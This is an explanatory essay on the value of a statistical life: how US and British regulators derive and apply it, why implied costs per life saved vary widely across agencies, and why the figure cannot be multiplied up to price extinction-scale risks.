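# The value of a statistical life and the limits of cost-benefit analysis for extinction-scale risk

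## How regulators price a small reduction in the risk of death

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death prevented. To decide whether to require stronger car roofs, cleaner drinking water or another backup pump at a nuclear plant, a government agency estimates how many deaths the measure would prevent, multiplies that number by the VSL and compares the result with the cost. American agencies now use values of roughly $11 million to $14 million. British officials call their equivalent the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) and set it much lower.

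The method was developed for hazards that kill people one or a few at a time, such as car crashes, falls at work and cancers from polluted air. Some economists and philosophers have since applied it to events that could kill everyone, including asteroid impacts, accidents at particle colliders and catastrophes caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Whether the calculation is still valid for these events depends a good deal on where the price comes from.

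### A hundred dollars each

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* uses an example to explain how the value of a statistical life (VSL) is calculated. In the example, 100,000 people each say how much they would pay to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000, and the average answer is $100. If all of them got this reduction, the group would have one fewer death that year, on average. The VSL is the total they would pay for it, which is 100,000 × $100, or $10 million.

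Each person in this example pays $100 for a small reduction in their risk of death, and together the reductions add up to one death prevented. The $10 million figure is a rate, like a price per tonne for something people only buy by the gram. Nobody has offered to pay $10 million, hardly anyone could, and nobody knows whose death the money prevents. The number of statistical lives is the size of the risk reduction multiplied by the number of people who receive it, so a reduction of one in a million for two million people counts as two statistical lives, and so does a reduction of one in ten million for twenty million people.

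The EPA once proposed replacing the phrase "value of a statistical life" (VSL) with "value of mortality risk" because the original makes people think of a mugger's demand, "Your money or your life!" The new value would be stated in dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying, so a VSL of $10 million would become $10 per micro-risk. The data and totals would not have changed, but the smaller unit makes it easier to see what people are paying for.

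The distinction between a known person and a statistical one goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). Schelling observed that strangers will send money for an operation to prolong one little girl's life, while few people are upset when a tax shortfall lets hospitals decay and slightly raises the number of preventable deaths. He treated the second case as a question about consumers and asked what a small reduction in risk is worth to the people who would get it, without trying to settle what a life is worth.

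Jacques Drèze and Michael Jones-Lee gave that question a formal answer, which Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19*, sets out as the standard model. A person faces a year that ends in one of two ways, alive or dead. Wealth is worth something to her in either case, since she may care about what she leaves to her family, but it is worth more to her if she lives. Her expected utility is her well-being in each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Spending on safety leaves her a little poorer in both outcomes and makes survival a little more likely. The VSL is the amount of money per unit of survival probability at which she is exactly indifferent to the trade:

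VSL = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ (expected utility lost by giving up one more dollar)

In this expression, the VSL rises with wealth, because a richer person has more to enjoy if she survives and feels the loss of a dollar less. The VSL is also a slope, measured at her current wealth and risk, so multiplying it by a small reduction in risk gives approximately what she would pay. In Hammitt's illustration, a person with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million would pay $990 to cut her risk by 1 in 10,000, while multiplication gives $1,000. The two figures diverge for larger reductions, and the discussion of large risks gives the formula.

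### Wages, surveys and smoke detectors

Small reductions in the risk of death are not sold on their own, so economists infer their price, mostly from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 in 10,000 workers a year and pays $1,000 more. Workers who take the riskier job are accepting $1,000 for that risk, which implies a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million. Real jobs differ in other ways too, so researchers use hedonic wage studies, which regress pay on fatality rates and control for education, industry and whatever else they can measure.

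When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its value of a statistical life in 2022, it reviewed the methods and listed three problems with wage studies. Official counts of deaths at work are incomplete, researchers never observe everything that determines a wage, and risk may be correlated with skill. NRC staff give the example of "coolheadedness". If people who take dangerous jobs are more alert than others and would earn more anyway, part of their apparent pay for danger is pay for skill. The staff add that many researchers still regard wage studies as the most promising source of estimates.

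Purchases of safety products give a second set of estimates. When a household buys a smoke detector or a driver pays for a safety option on a car, the price is known and researchers can estimate the reduction in risk. The results are of the same order of magnitude as those from the wage studies, but somewhat lower because a person can only buy the product or not. The price shows that the protection was worth at least that much to the buyer, who might have been willing to pay double.

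Surveys are the most flexible method, since the researcher can describe whatever hazard the agency cares about and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. But the respondents aren't spending real money, and few people know what a change in risk of a few in a million is worth to them. NRC staff point out that regulators usually want to price changes that small.

EPA bases its current value on 26 estimates, 21 from labor markets and five from surveys. They range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars, as listed in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024). Kniesner and Leeth (1991) estimated $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. EPA fitted a Weibull distribution (a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative) to the 26 estimates and took its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million.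 The studies all date from 1974 to 1991, and EPA warns that they may reflect obsolete preferences and that many of the wage estimates may suffer from considerable measurement error.

The studies all involve small risks. Across ordinary jobs, the chance of a fatal injury is about 1 in 10,000 a year or less, and even in the deadliest trades, such as logging, it is around 1 in 1,000. EPA says its regulations typically bring reductions "ranging up to 1 in 1,000 per year", so the largest are about the size of the highest risks in the wage data. A 40-year-old American has about a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying of any cause within the year. The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal rulemaking, told agencies in its 2003 Circular A-4 that the VSL and related terms have "no application to an identifiable individual or to very large reductions in individual risks", according to a passage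 reproduced by NRC staff.

### The official values

The US Department of Transportation has the highest of the American values considered here. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page with figures effective from March 2026, puts the VSL at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars. The department started with a value of $9.1 million for 2012, based on a literature review, and has since raised it for inflation and growth in real incomes. Its *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* assumes an income elasticity of 1.0, which means that the VSL rises by 1 percent when real incomes rise by 1 percent. Other agencies use the department's figures. A 2024 US Coast Guard memo uses the department's value for 2023, $13.2 million, and expresses it as $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

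EPA recommends using its $10.7 million figure, updated to the price year of the analysis, for everyone, regardless of age, income or health. In January 2026, however, it stopped converting some air-pollution deaths into dollars in its rules. Different price years explain only part of the gap between EPA's figure and the Department of Transportation's, which was $12.5 million for 2022. EPA also relies on older studies and has adjusted their average only for inflation.

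The NRC also has to convert radiation doses into deaths, because the safety measures it considers reduce doses. It measures the total dose to a population in person-rem, so 1,000 people who each receive one rem have received 1,000 person-rem. The 2026 version of NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* starts from a VSL of $9.0 million in 2014 dollars, which is the average of the transport and EPA values (NRC 2022). It adjusts this for inflation and income growth, using an income elasticity of 0.5, to get $12.6 million in 2025 dollars. It then multiplies by EPA's cancer coefficient of 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem to get about $7,300 per person-rem. A filter that spares the surrounding population 1,000 person-rem therefore prevents 0.58 expected deaths and is worth about $7.3 million. For sensitivity tests, NRC staff also use $4,300 and $10,700 per person-rem, which correspond to VSLs of $7.4 million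 and $18.4 million.

Such values can stay in use after the reasons for them no longer hold. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first set a dollar value on radiation exposure in 1975, estimates from earlier studies ranged from $10 to $980 per person-rem. The commission found no consensus and settled on $1,000 "as an interim measure". That figure is still in the federal regulation on routine releases from reactors, where NRC staff and licensees must use it. Elsewhere in its work, the commission values the same dose at more than seven times as much.

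In Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, values a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices (*Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*). Of this, £1,694,000 is "human cost", the money value HSE puts on the loss of life itself, and £570,000 is financial cost, which covers lost output, insurance, health care and administration. The Department for Transport publishes its own value in the *TAG data book* (2018), a set of appraisal tables that it revises regularly. A minister told Parliament that the department's figure was £1.14 million in 2000 prices for both road and rail deaths (Hansard 2002). The research behind that figure asked people how much they would pay to reduce risks on the road. The department's casualty values also include direct economic costs, according to Transport Scotland, which applies them to collisions on Scottish roads.

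| Agency | Value per expected death prevented | Price year |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | 2025 |
| NRC | $12.6 million (low $7.4 million, high $18.4 million) | 2025 |
| EPA | $10.7 million | 2022 |
| HSE | £2.264 million | 2025 |

At recent exchange rates, the British workplace figure is about a fifth of the American transport figure. Income explains some of the gap but hardly all of it, and differences in the studies and methods chosen must account for much of the rest. Agencies also disagree about whether the cause of death should change the price. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which uses values from 2003, doubles the figure for deaths from cancer. EPA has considered a cancer premium for years but still recommends a single value.

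### The net-benefit test

With a price in hand, the test itself is one line:

net benefit = (expected deaths prevented × VSL) − cost

Suppose a rule would lower the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for ten million drivers. It would prevent 100 expected deaths a year, worth $1.42 billion at $14.2 million each. The rule passes a cost-benefit test if it costs less than that per year. A full analysis also counts injuries, illness and property damage, and discounts future benefits, but the prevented deaths often make up most of the total benefit.

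EPA describes a rule as passing a cost-benefit test if the people who gain from it could in principle compensate those who lose, leaving everyone better off. Nobody has to pay the compensation. For that reason among others, agencies don't treat the result as final. EPA considers ethics, enforceability and the distribution of gains and losses separately, and the Coast Guard tells its economists in its memo that quantified benefits aren't the sole basis for calling a regulation justified. Among federal environmental statutes, only the Safe Drinking Water Act explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, and the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act forbid one. The general requirement comes from a presidential order, which covers rules expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more.

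The formula uses expected fatalities, which are calculated by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its number of deaths and adding the results. A hazard that is certain to kill ten people carries ten expected fatalities. So does a 1 in 100 chance of an explosion that kills 1,000 people, or a 1 in 800 million chance of an event that kills all of the roughly eight billion people alive. Under the net-benefit test, removing any one of these hazards has the same value.

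The last of them is an extinction-scale risk, a risk of an event that could kill all or nearly all people alive. An existential catastrophe is a wider category that covers human extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. If such a tyranny killed nobody, it would add nothing to expected fatalities, so a test that counts only deaths would put its cost at zero.

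For a guardrail or a water filter the formula makes four assumptions that hardly anyone needs to think about.

Using the value of a statistical life assumes that the change in risk is small for each person. The estimates come from people who gave up small amounts of money for small reductions in risk, and in the standard model the amount they are willing to pay per unit of risk reduction falls as the reduction grows.

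Using the value of a statistical life assumes that the deaths are separate. A worker who takes extra pay for a dangerous job is accepting a risk to her own life, and if she dies, her family, her town and everyone else carry on. EPA lists "ordinary/catastrophic" among eight features of a hazard that affect how people perceive it. But its science advisers found enough evidence to adjust the value only for the timing of the risk, through changes in income over time and delay. EPA therefore values a death in a catastrophe the same as any other.

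Pricing a risk reduction with the value of a statistical life (VSL) assumes that the probabilities are known, because regulators multiply the VSL by the change in the risk of death. Statisticians can count deaths at work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a coefficient that converts radiation doses into expected cancers.

Regulators' method also assumes that there will be survivors to pay. If the 100,000 people in EPA's example were all 40-year-old Americans, about 200 of them would die during the year, and the other 99,800 would survive to bear the cost and enjoy the benefit. After an extinction, no one would be left to pay compensation or receive it.

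## Why the implied cost per life saved differs so widely between agencies

No American agency now officially values a prevented death at more than about $14 million, so none would pay more than that to prevent one if it held every rule to the net-benefit test. Yet agencies have adopted rules that cost from about $100,000 to more than $100 million per death prevented, in 1984 dollars. This range matters for catastrophic risk because someone who doubts that the value of a life can be inferred from wages might instead start from what governments spend to save one, and scale that up.

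### Two worked examples

The implied cost per life saved is the net cost of a safety measure divided by the number of deaths officials expect it to prevent. To calculate the net cost, analysts subtract the value of the measure's other benefits, such as fewer injuries and less damage to cars, from its total cost.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calculates the cost per life saved for a rule that saves lives cheaply in *Ranking Regulatory Investments in Public Health*, a chapter of a federal budget document. In 1995 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required carmakers to protect people's heads better in impacts with the car's upper interior. NHTSA estimated that the rule would cost $640 million a year and prevent 873 to 1,045 deaths a year once every car on the road complied. Carmakers pay when they build a car, but the crashes happen over the years that people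 drive it. OMB therefore discounted the prevented deaths at 7 percent a year, so that a death prevented next year counts as about 0.93 of one prevented now. This reduced the range to 611 to 732. OMB also discounted the serious injuries prevented, valued them at $220 million to $324 million and subtracted that value from the cost. After adjusting for inflation, it arrived at $665,000 to $705,000 per life saved in 2001 dollars.

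Controls on radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $2.8 million a year and save at most one life per decade, according to an article by Tammy Tengs, a researcher on the cost of saving lives, for NCPA, an American think tank. Each life saved therefore costs at least $28 million, roughly 40 times as much as under the car rule.

### The league tables

Analysts call a ranking of such figures a league table. The one that started the argument is in Morrall (1986), *A Review of the Record*. John Morrall, an economist at OMB, found 44 federal rules with fairly complete figures, of which agencies had adopted 26, proposed 10 and rejected eight. Most of the figures are agency forecasts from the time of the decision, but Morrall changed some of them. Where an agency had used its highest estimate of a risk, he used a middle one. Where an agency had assumed that a safety rule would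 prevent all of the accidents it addressed, he often assumed about half. He counted 50 avoided hospital stays as one avoided death, and he discounted both costs and deaths at 10 percent a year.

| Rule | Agency | Status in 1986 | Deaths prevented per year | Cost per life saved (1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible steering columns (1967) | NHTSA | Adopted | 1,300 | $100,000 |
| Trihalomethanes in drinking water (1979) | EPA | Adopted | 322 | $300,000 |
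| Asbestos at work (1972) | OSHA | Adopted | 396 | $7.4 million |
| Waste from active uranium mills (1983) | EPA | Adopted | 2.1 | $53 million |
| Arsenic at work (1978) | OSHA | Adopted | 11.7 | $92.5 million |
| Radiation from phosphorus plants (1984) | EPA | Rejected | 0.046 | $270 million |
| Formaldehyde at work (1985) | OSHA | Proposed | 0.01 | $72 billion |

Together, the adopted rules of the three transport agencies cost one eighty-third as much per life saved as those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, and one fortieth as much as EPA's. Costs varied even more within an agency. EPA's uranium rule cost 177 times as much per life saved as its drinking water rule. Morrall thought that the kind of hazard mattered more than the agency. The median cost per life saved was $500,000 for the safety rules, which deal with accidents, and $37.6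 million for the health rules, all of which dealt with cancer.

Morrall's phosphorus entry is ten times the figure Tengs gives for the same kind of plant. The two may describe different controls, and Morrall's is for a proposal that EPA rejected, but a gap that large is a reason to be wary of any single entry in these tables.

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) covered a wider range of measures, including medical treatments. It took the costs of 587 measures from 229 documents, selected from about 1,200. It counted years of life saved, which gives more weight to a child's death than to an old person's. (OMB counts the death of a 40-year-old as about 13 life-years after discounting.) The median cost per life-year was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling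 toxins. Individual measures ranged from net savings to costs of over $10 billion per life-year.

In 1996 Tengs and one of her coauthors, John Graham, estimated that the same spending could save about 60,000 more lives a year if it went first to the measures with the lowest cost per life saved. Graham called the loss of these lives "statistical murder". They based the estimate on the costs and effects of 185 measures and on experts' estimates of how widely each was in use.

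OMB's later table covers ten rules from 1995 to 2000 with enough data for the calculation. The car rule costs about $50,000 per life-year, and OSHA's limit on the solvent methylene chloride costs $1.16 million. The estimate for one EPA rule on by-products of water disinfection ranged from less than zero to infinity. The upper end was infinite because the agency could not rule out that the rule would save nobody.

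### Discounting, rejected rules and missing benefits

Cancers caused by a workplace chemical can take decades to appear, and Morrall's method heavily discounts deaths that far in the future. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticized this discounting in 1998, citing OSHA's arsenic standard among her examples. The standard would prevent 11.7 deaths a year, but discounting reduced that figure to about 0.35. Morrall's table lists the 11.7 deaths next to a cost per life saved that he calculated from the 0.35.

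Those numbers let us redo the calculation at other discount rates. At $92.5 million per life and 0.35 discounted lives saved a year, the standard cost about $32 million a year. Discounting at 10 percent a year reduces 11.7 deaths to 0.35 if they occur about 37 years later. If all the deaths occur after that delay, the implied cost per life saved varies with the discount rate as follows.

| Discount rate | Deaths counted per year | Implied cost per life saved |
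|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.7 | $2.8 million |
| 3% | 3.9 | $8 million |
| 7% | 1.0 | $33 million |
| 10% | 0.35 | $92.5 million |

Heinzerling calculated that without Morrall's adjustments to the agencies' estimates, all but two of his 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life.

Donohue (1999) defended discounting future lives against its critics in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. Morrall had already argued that if analysts discount costs but not lives, a rule that saves 100 people in ten years beats an equally costly one that saves 99 people today. OMB adds that an agency discounting lives more slowly than money would always do better to wait another year before acting. These are good arguments for using the same rate for both, but they don't justify a rate of 10 percent. OMB describes the usual range of opinion as 3 to 7 percent. At 3 percent, the arsenic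 standard still costs about 80 times as much per life saved as the steering columns, whose cost per life would change much less because crashes begin soon after a car is sold.

Heinzerling also objected that many of the rules never took effect. She was right about the extremes, since agencies had rejected or only proposed the 11 most expensive rules in Morrall's table. But he reported adopted rules separately, and their cost per life saved still ranged from $100,000 to $132 million.

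The objection is more serious for Tengs and Graham's total. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate Over Regulatory Reform*, argued that Graham had encouraged people to blame federal regulation for 60,000 deaths a year, although the data did not support this. Tengs and Graham's study included 79 toxin controls that no regulation had ever required. If nobody was paying for those controls, there was no money to move from them to cheaper measures. Heinzerling (2003) wrote that she had asked both researchers how much use of these controls they had assumed, that neither had answered, and that Tengs's published reply did not settle the question either. The 60,000 figure is hard to use for any purpose until that assumption is known.

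Richard Parker, another law professor, argued in *Grading the Government* (2003) that league tables count every unquantified benefit as zero and treat forecasts as measurements. OMB acknowledges that leaving out important benefits may substantially overstate a rule's cost per life, and its figure for an EPA rule on nitrogen oxides leaves out lung damage, harm to ecosystems and possible deaths from ozone. Researchers can check some forecasts after a rule takes effect. Viscusi and Dalafave (2022) estimated from national data for 1990 to 2019 that a rule on child-resistant cigarette lighters had cut injuries among the young children it was meant to protect by 71 percent. A league table built from such studies would be much more useful, though one for cancer would take a long time to build.

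Morrall returned to the subject in *Saving Lives* (2003), with 76 rules from 1967 to 2001. He replied that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes, and he again found that rules against accidents saved lives more cheaply than rules against cancer. Tengs's group and OMB found the same. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all discount delayed deaths and had professional ties. Graham later ran the OMB office where Morrall had compiled his first table. Still, accident rules have come out cheaper under every method tried. It seems believable that the most expensive adopted rules cost perhaps 50 to 100 times as much per life saved as the cheapest. The ratios in the hundreds of thousands result largely from a 10 percent discount rate and from the inclusion of rules that agencies had not adopted.

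### Why agencies spend so unevenly

Differences in the law explain a good part of the variation. Morrall pointed out that safety statutes require "reasonable" or "practicable" protection, whereas health statutes require absolute or nearly absolute protection. His examples include the Delaney clause, which bans cancer-causing food additives, and parts of the Clean Air Act. Sinden (2014), in *Formality and Informality*, writes that Congress has largely rejected cost-benefit analysis in environmental law and told agencies to base their decisions on feasibility or public health instead. An agency with these instructions can calculate a cost per life saved but may have no power to act on the result.

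There is even something close to an experiment. The Clean Air Act barred EPA from considering costs when it regulated toxic air pollutants, but the economists Cropper and Van Houtven found signs that before 1987 the agency did so anyway. It generally left benzene and vinyl chloride alone unless they would cause more than one extra cancer death per 10,000 people exposed. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) summarizes their estimates: about $15 million per life saved before 1987, and $194 million per cancer case avoided after a court ordered tighter controls. The agency and the type of hazard were the same, and the cost went up about thirteenfold. (The later figure counts cancer cases, some of which people survive, so the cost per death would be higher still.)

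The cost per life saved also depends on how large the risk is to begin with and how much of it a regulator tries to remove. The risks in Morrall's table differ by a factor of about 100,000, from one or two deaths a year per 1,000 workers to a few per 100 million people, and removing the last traces of a small risk tends to be expensive. OSHA's proposed rule on explosive grain dust would have cost an average of $2.8 million per life saved. However, most of the lives saved would have been at large export elevators, while small country elevators would have borne most of the cost. Excluding the country elevators would have sharply lowered the average, since each additional life saved by including them would have cost well over $2.8 million.

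Agencies have also put different dollar values on a life. Vaupel (1981) reviewed 35 policy analyses and found that those that valued lives used figures from $55,000 to $7 million. Fifteen of them counted only the earnings lost to death. Values have varied less since then, but the Congressional Research Service, in *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, reports that OMB gives a range and lets each agency choose. Discounting has also become more consistent, according to *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, although OMB's own table discounted life-years at 5 percent for EPA rules and 7 percent for the others.

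Fear is another reason for the differences. People dislike a hazard more when they don't know how big it is, and Viscusi argues in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that this dislike among voters has influenced policy. He compared 267 synthetic chemicals with 98 natural ones. About half of each group caused cancer and the synthetic ones were less potent, yet the Food and Drug Administration regulated 47 percent of the synthetic chemicals and 34 percent of the natural ones.

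Governments also seem to accept a higher cost per life saved when people can't control the risk. Britain's official value is the same for rail and road deaths, but in 1999 the government required rail companies to fit equipment that automatically brakes a train passing a red signal, at a cost of several times that value for each death it was likely to prevent. Passengers can do nothing about a missed signal, while most drivers believe they can avoid a crash.

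Presidents have tried to reduce these differences. In 1981 Reagan ordered agencies to adopt rules only when the benefits exceeded the costs, as far as the law allowed. Among the rules adopted afterwards, the variance in cost per life saved was a third of what it had been, although the median rose from $1.3 million to $2.8 million. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham drew on his time at OMB to argue that cost-benefit analysis often helps protective rules survive, despite its reputation for blocking them.

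In 1992, OMB suspended its review of an OSHA rule on air contaminants because the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. OMB reasoned that people who pay for a rule have less money to spend on their own health. Congress's auditors objected that nobody had shown that lower incomes caused the extra deaths. Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, tried to avoid that objection by deriving the effect from the VSL and the share of extra income that people spend on health. They estimated that a rule starts to cause more deaths than it prevents when it costs around $100 million per life saved, with a range of $75.4 million to $123.2 million in 2015 dollars.

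After adjustment for inflation, five of Morrall's 26 adopted rules cost more than that per life saved, including OSHA's arsenic standard. Without discounting, the arsenic standard costs only about $6 million per life in the same dollars. So on this test, whether the standard saved more people than it killed depends largely on the discount rate.

### EPA stops pricing deaths from air pollution

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The change appeared in a rule that weakened limits on power plant turbines. EPA cited uncertainty, writing that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision" (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits in setting air pollution rules*). It will still estimate what the rules cost industry. A spokesperson said that not monetizing the health effects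 doesn't mean ignoring them.

Richard Revesz, an environmental law scholar at New York University, said in *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits of air pollution rules* (KIOS, 2026) that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore than costs with one. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, said the agency could publish a range, as it had before.

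Goffman has the stronger argument. EPA had estimated that its stricter limit on fine particles could bring up to $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution rules* (2026). Even if that estimate was ten times too high, the benefits would be several times the cost. Leaving a benefit out of the net-benefit formula counts it as zero, which is also a precise number and almost certainly a wrong one. If uncertainty about the size of a benefit were enough reason to leave it out, agencies would also have to leave out the benefits of nearly every measure against human extinction, where the probabilities are far less certain than the effects of soot.

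EPA described the change as temporary but gave no date for reversing it. The fine-particle limit itself remains in force. In June a federal appeals court turned down the administration's request to revoke it (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). In July another court found that EPA had broken the law in carrying it out (Silva, 2026, *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*). The agency now has until February 6, 2027 to name the areas that exceed the limit (Jones, 2026, *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks*). EPA can't weigh costs when it sets such limits, so the missing dollar figures matter mainly for other rules, like the one on turbines.

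### What spending reveals about the value of a life

Suppose a government wanted to price a measure that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the measure would prevent 8,000 expected deaths. It would be worth $800 million at the steering column rule's cost per life saved, and $740 billion at the arsenic standard's. Both are American rules, adopted eleven years apart, and nothing in the record establishes which one is the precedent.

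Neither figure shows what anyone thought a life was worth. NHTSA found a cheap way to save drivers, at $100,000 per life, and would presumably have paid more. OSHA's cost per life resulted from a law that required something close to full protection. To learn the most that an agency would pay, an analyst needs the cost of the last life it chose to save and of the next one it chose not to, but Morrall had only averages.

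Morrall's table hints at a limit on the cost per life that agencies would accept. The 26 adopted rules cost at most $132 million per life, and the eight rejected rules cost at least $142 million. In 1978, OSHA adopted one standard for the chemical acrylonitrile at $37.6 million per life and rejected another at $308 million. But seven of the eight rejections came from EPA, the cutoff would move with a different discount rate, and Morrall warned that the data don't show how much cost influenced the decisions. In today's prices, the cutoff would also be close to 30 times the highest official VSL.

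Estimates of what individuals will pay for their own safety vary much less than the costs implied by agencies' rules. Morrall counted 16 careful studies, with values from $400,000 to $9.7 million per life. A government that wants to price deaths in a catastrophe has to rely on studies like these, which measure what people pay to avoid very small risks.

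## Why the price cannot be multiplied up to large risks and whole populations

The VSL comes from small payments for small reductions in risk. Multiplying one person's payment by a million people is reasonable because each person has their own income. But multiplying it by a thousand to price a reduction a thousand times as large for the same person assumes that she has a thousand times as much to spend. Economists call such a large change non-marginal, meaning that paying for it would noticeably alter her wealth, or that the change itself would noticeably alter her chance of survival. Preventing a likely extinction would be a non-marginal change for everyone at once.

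### What one person would pay

The standard model that Hammitt sets out also shows how quickly the price falls as the risk reduction grows. Write w for a person's wealth, s for her probability of surviving the year, and L(w) and B(w) for her utility if she lives and if she dies. Her expected utility is

U = s × L(w) + (1 − s) × B(w)

Suppose she can buy a tiny increase in survival, ds, for a tiny payment, dw. The purchase makes L a little more likely and B a little less likely, a gain of (L − B) × ds. It also leaves her with less money whether she lives or dies. If one more dollar would add L′ to her utility alive and B′ to her utility dead, the payment costs her [s × L′ + (1 − s) × B′] × dw. The most she would pay is the amount at which the gain equals the loss, so

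VSL = dw ÷ ds = (L − B) ÷ [s × L′ + (1 − s) × B′]

A person's VSL falls as she buys more safety. Each payment leaves her poorer, and a poorer person has a lower VSL. Her higher chance of survival also lowers her VSL, because she is more likely to be alive to need the money she spends. For a healthy person, this second effect is tiny. Raising her chance of survival from 99 to 100 percent lowers her VSL by at most 1 percent on its own, so nearly all of the decline comes from having less wealth.

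How steep the decline is depends on the wealth elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which the VSL falls when wealth falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is 1, and if an extra dollar is worth nothing to her once she is dead, the model gives a simple formula for the wealth she has left after paying the most she would pay:

remaining wealth = w₀ × (1 + d/s₀)^(−V₀s₀/w₀)

Here d is the gain in survival, and w₀, s₀ and V₀ are her wealth, survival probability and VSL at the start. If Hammitt's person, who has $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, starts with a 99 percent chance of surviving the year, the exponent is −165. Each further reduction of 1 in 10,000 in her risk of death then costs her about 1.7 percent of her remaining money. She pays $992 for the first reduction but only $190 for the hundredth, by which time she has about $11,600 left.

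| Reduction in this year's risk | VSL × reduction | Payment, elasticity 1 | Payment, elasticity 3 | Payment, elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

Multiplying up the price of a small risk reduction gives a figure about 9 percent higher than she would pay for a reduction of 1 in 1,000. For a reduction of 1 in 100, the figure is twice what she would pay and more than she owns.

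Hammitt doubts that anyone would pay even $48,600 to remove a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a given year. American households with about $62,000 in pre-tax income spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food, so paying that much would require extreme cuts in nearly everything else. A higher elasticity would lower the payment, but most studies find an elasticity of 1 or less. The highest estimate he cites is 3, from surveys in Chengdu, China, in 2005 and 2016, and that still gives a payment of $31,100.

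He offers two explanations. People may keep mental accounts and refuse to spend more than a certain share of their income on safety, whatever the risk. If that share is 20 percent, the elasticity is effectively five times as high as the usual estimates. Or people may be making no mistake and would really spend almost everything they have to stay alive. A survey by Shrime and colleagues (2018) offers some evidence for this. Americans imagined that they had a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. But the money was imaginary, and the chances of cure ranged from 10 to 90 percent, whereas a healthy person might face a 1 in 100 risk of death. Nobody has good data on what people pay for reductions of that size.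 Across the elasticities in the table, the price per expected death prevented is between $1.6 million and $4.9 million, so the official VSL is too high by at least a factor of two.

The budget is even tighter when the hazard is permanent. People can draw on savings once to escape a single dangerous year, but they would have to pay for ongoing protection out of each year's income.

The price can also go up. A person who will probably die this year is unlikely to be around to spend her money, so she will pay more for any improvement in her chances. John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser called this the dead-anyway effect in 1996. If Hammitt's person has only a 50 percent chance of surviving, her VSL rises from $10 million to as much as $19.8 million, and she pays $1,950 instead of $992 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000. For a reduction of 1 in 100, she pays $57,700 instead of $48,600, a proportionally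 smaller increase, because she still has only $60,000.

Hammitt is wary of letting the dead-anyway effect guide public spending. Elderly people may be willing to spend freely because they expect to need the money less, but that doesn't justify spending the money of younger people, who will need it. The same caution applies to anyone with heirs, because they can use the money after she dies. Extinction leaves no heirs, so the effect is easier to defend for a society that is likely to perish as a whole than for a single patient.

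### From one person to a country

About 340 million people live in the United States. At $10 million each, their statistical lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. If this were the value of preventing the deaths of all Americans, a program to do so would pass the net-benefit test even if it cost everything the country could produce for the next century.

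No government could raise that sum. Each person would have to pay $10 million, but if they each had $60,000, as in Hammitt's example, together they could pay at most about $20 trillion, and they would have nothing left to live on. A government can borrow, but somebody has to repay the loan out of later production, which is also too small. Richard Posner, an American judge, got a smaller total when he priced extinction because he assumed a much lower value per life, but he still multiplied that value by the number of lives.

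Multiplication fails when the risk reduction is large, and the number of people who would die has little to do with it. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of human extinction this year by one in a million. That is a smaller change in each American's risk of death than those in most of the wage studies, and each would pay about $10 for it, or $3.4 billion in total. Multiplying $3.4 quadrillion by one in a million gives the same answer, which is a fair estimate of what Americans would pay for their own survival. If the measure lowered the risk by 1 in 100, multiplication would give $34 trillion, more than a year's output. Hammitt's formula with an elasticity of 1 gives less than half of that, $16.5 trillion, and he thinks even the individual payment behind this figure is implausibly large.

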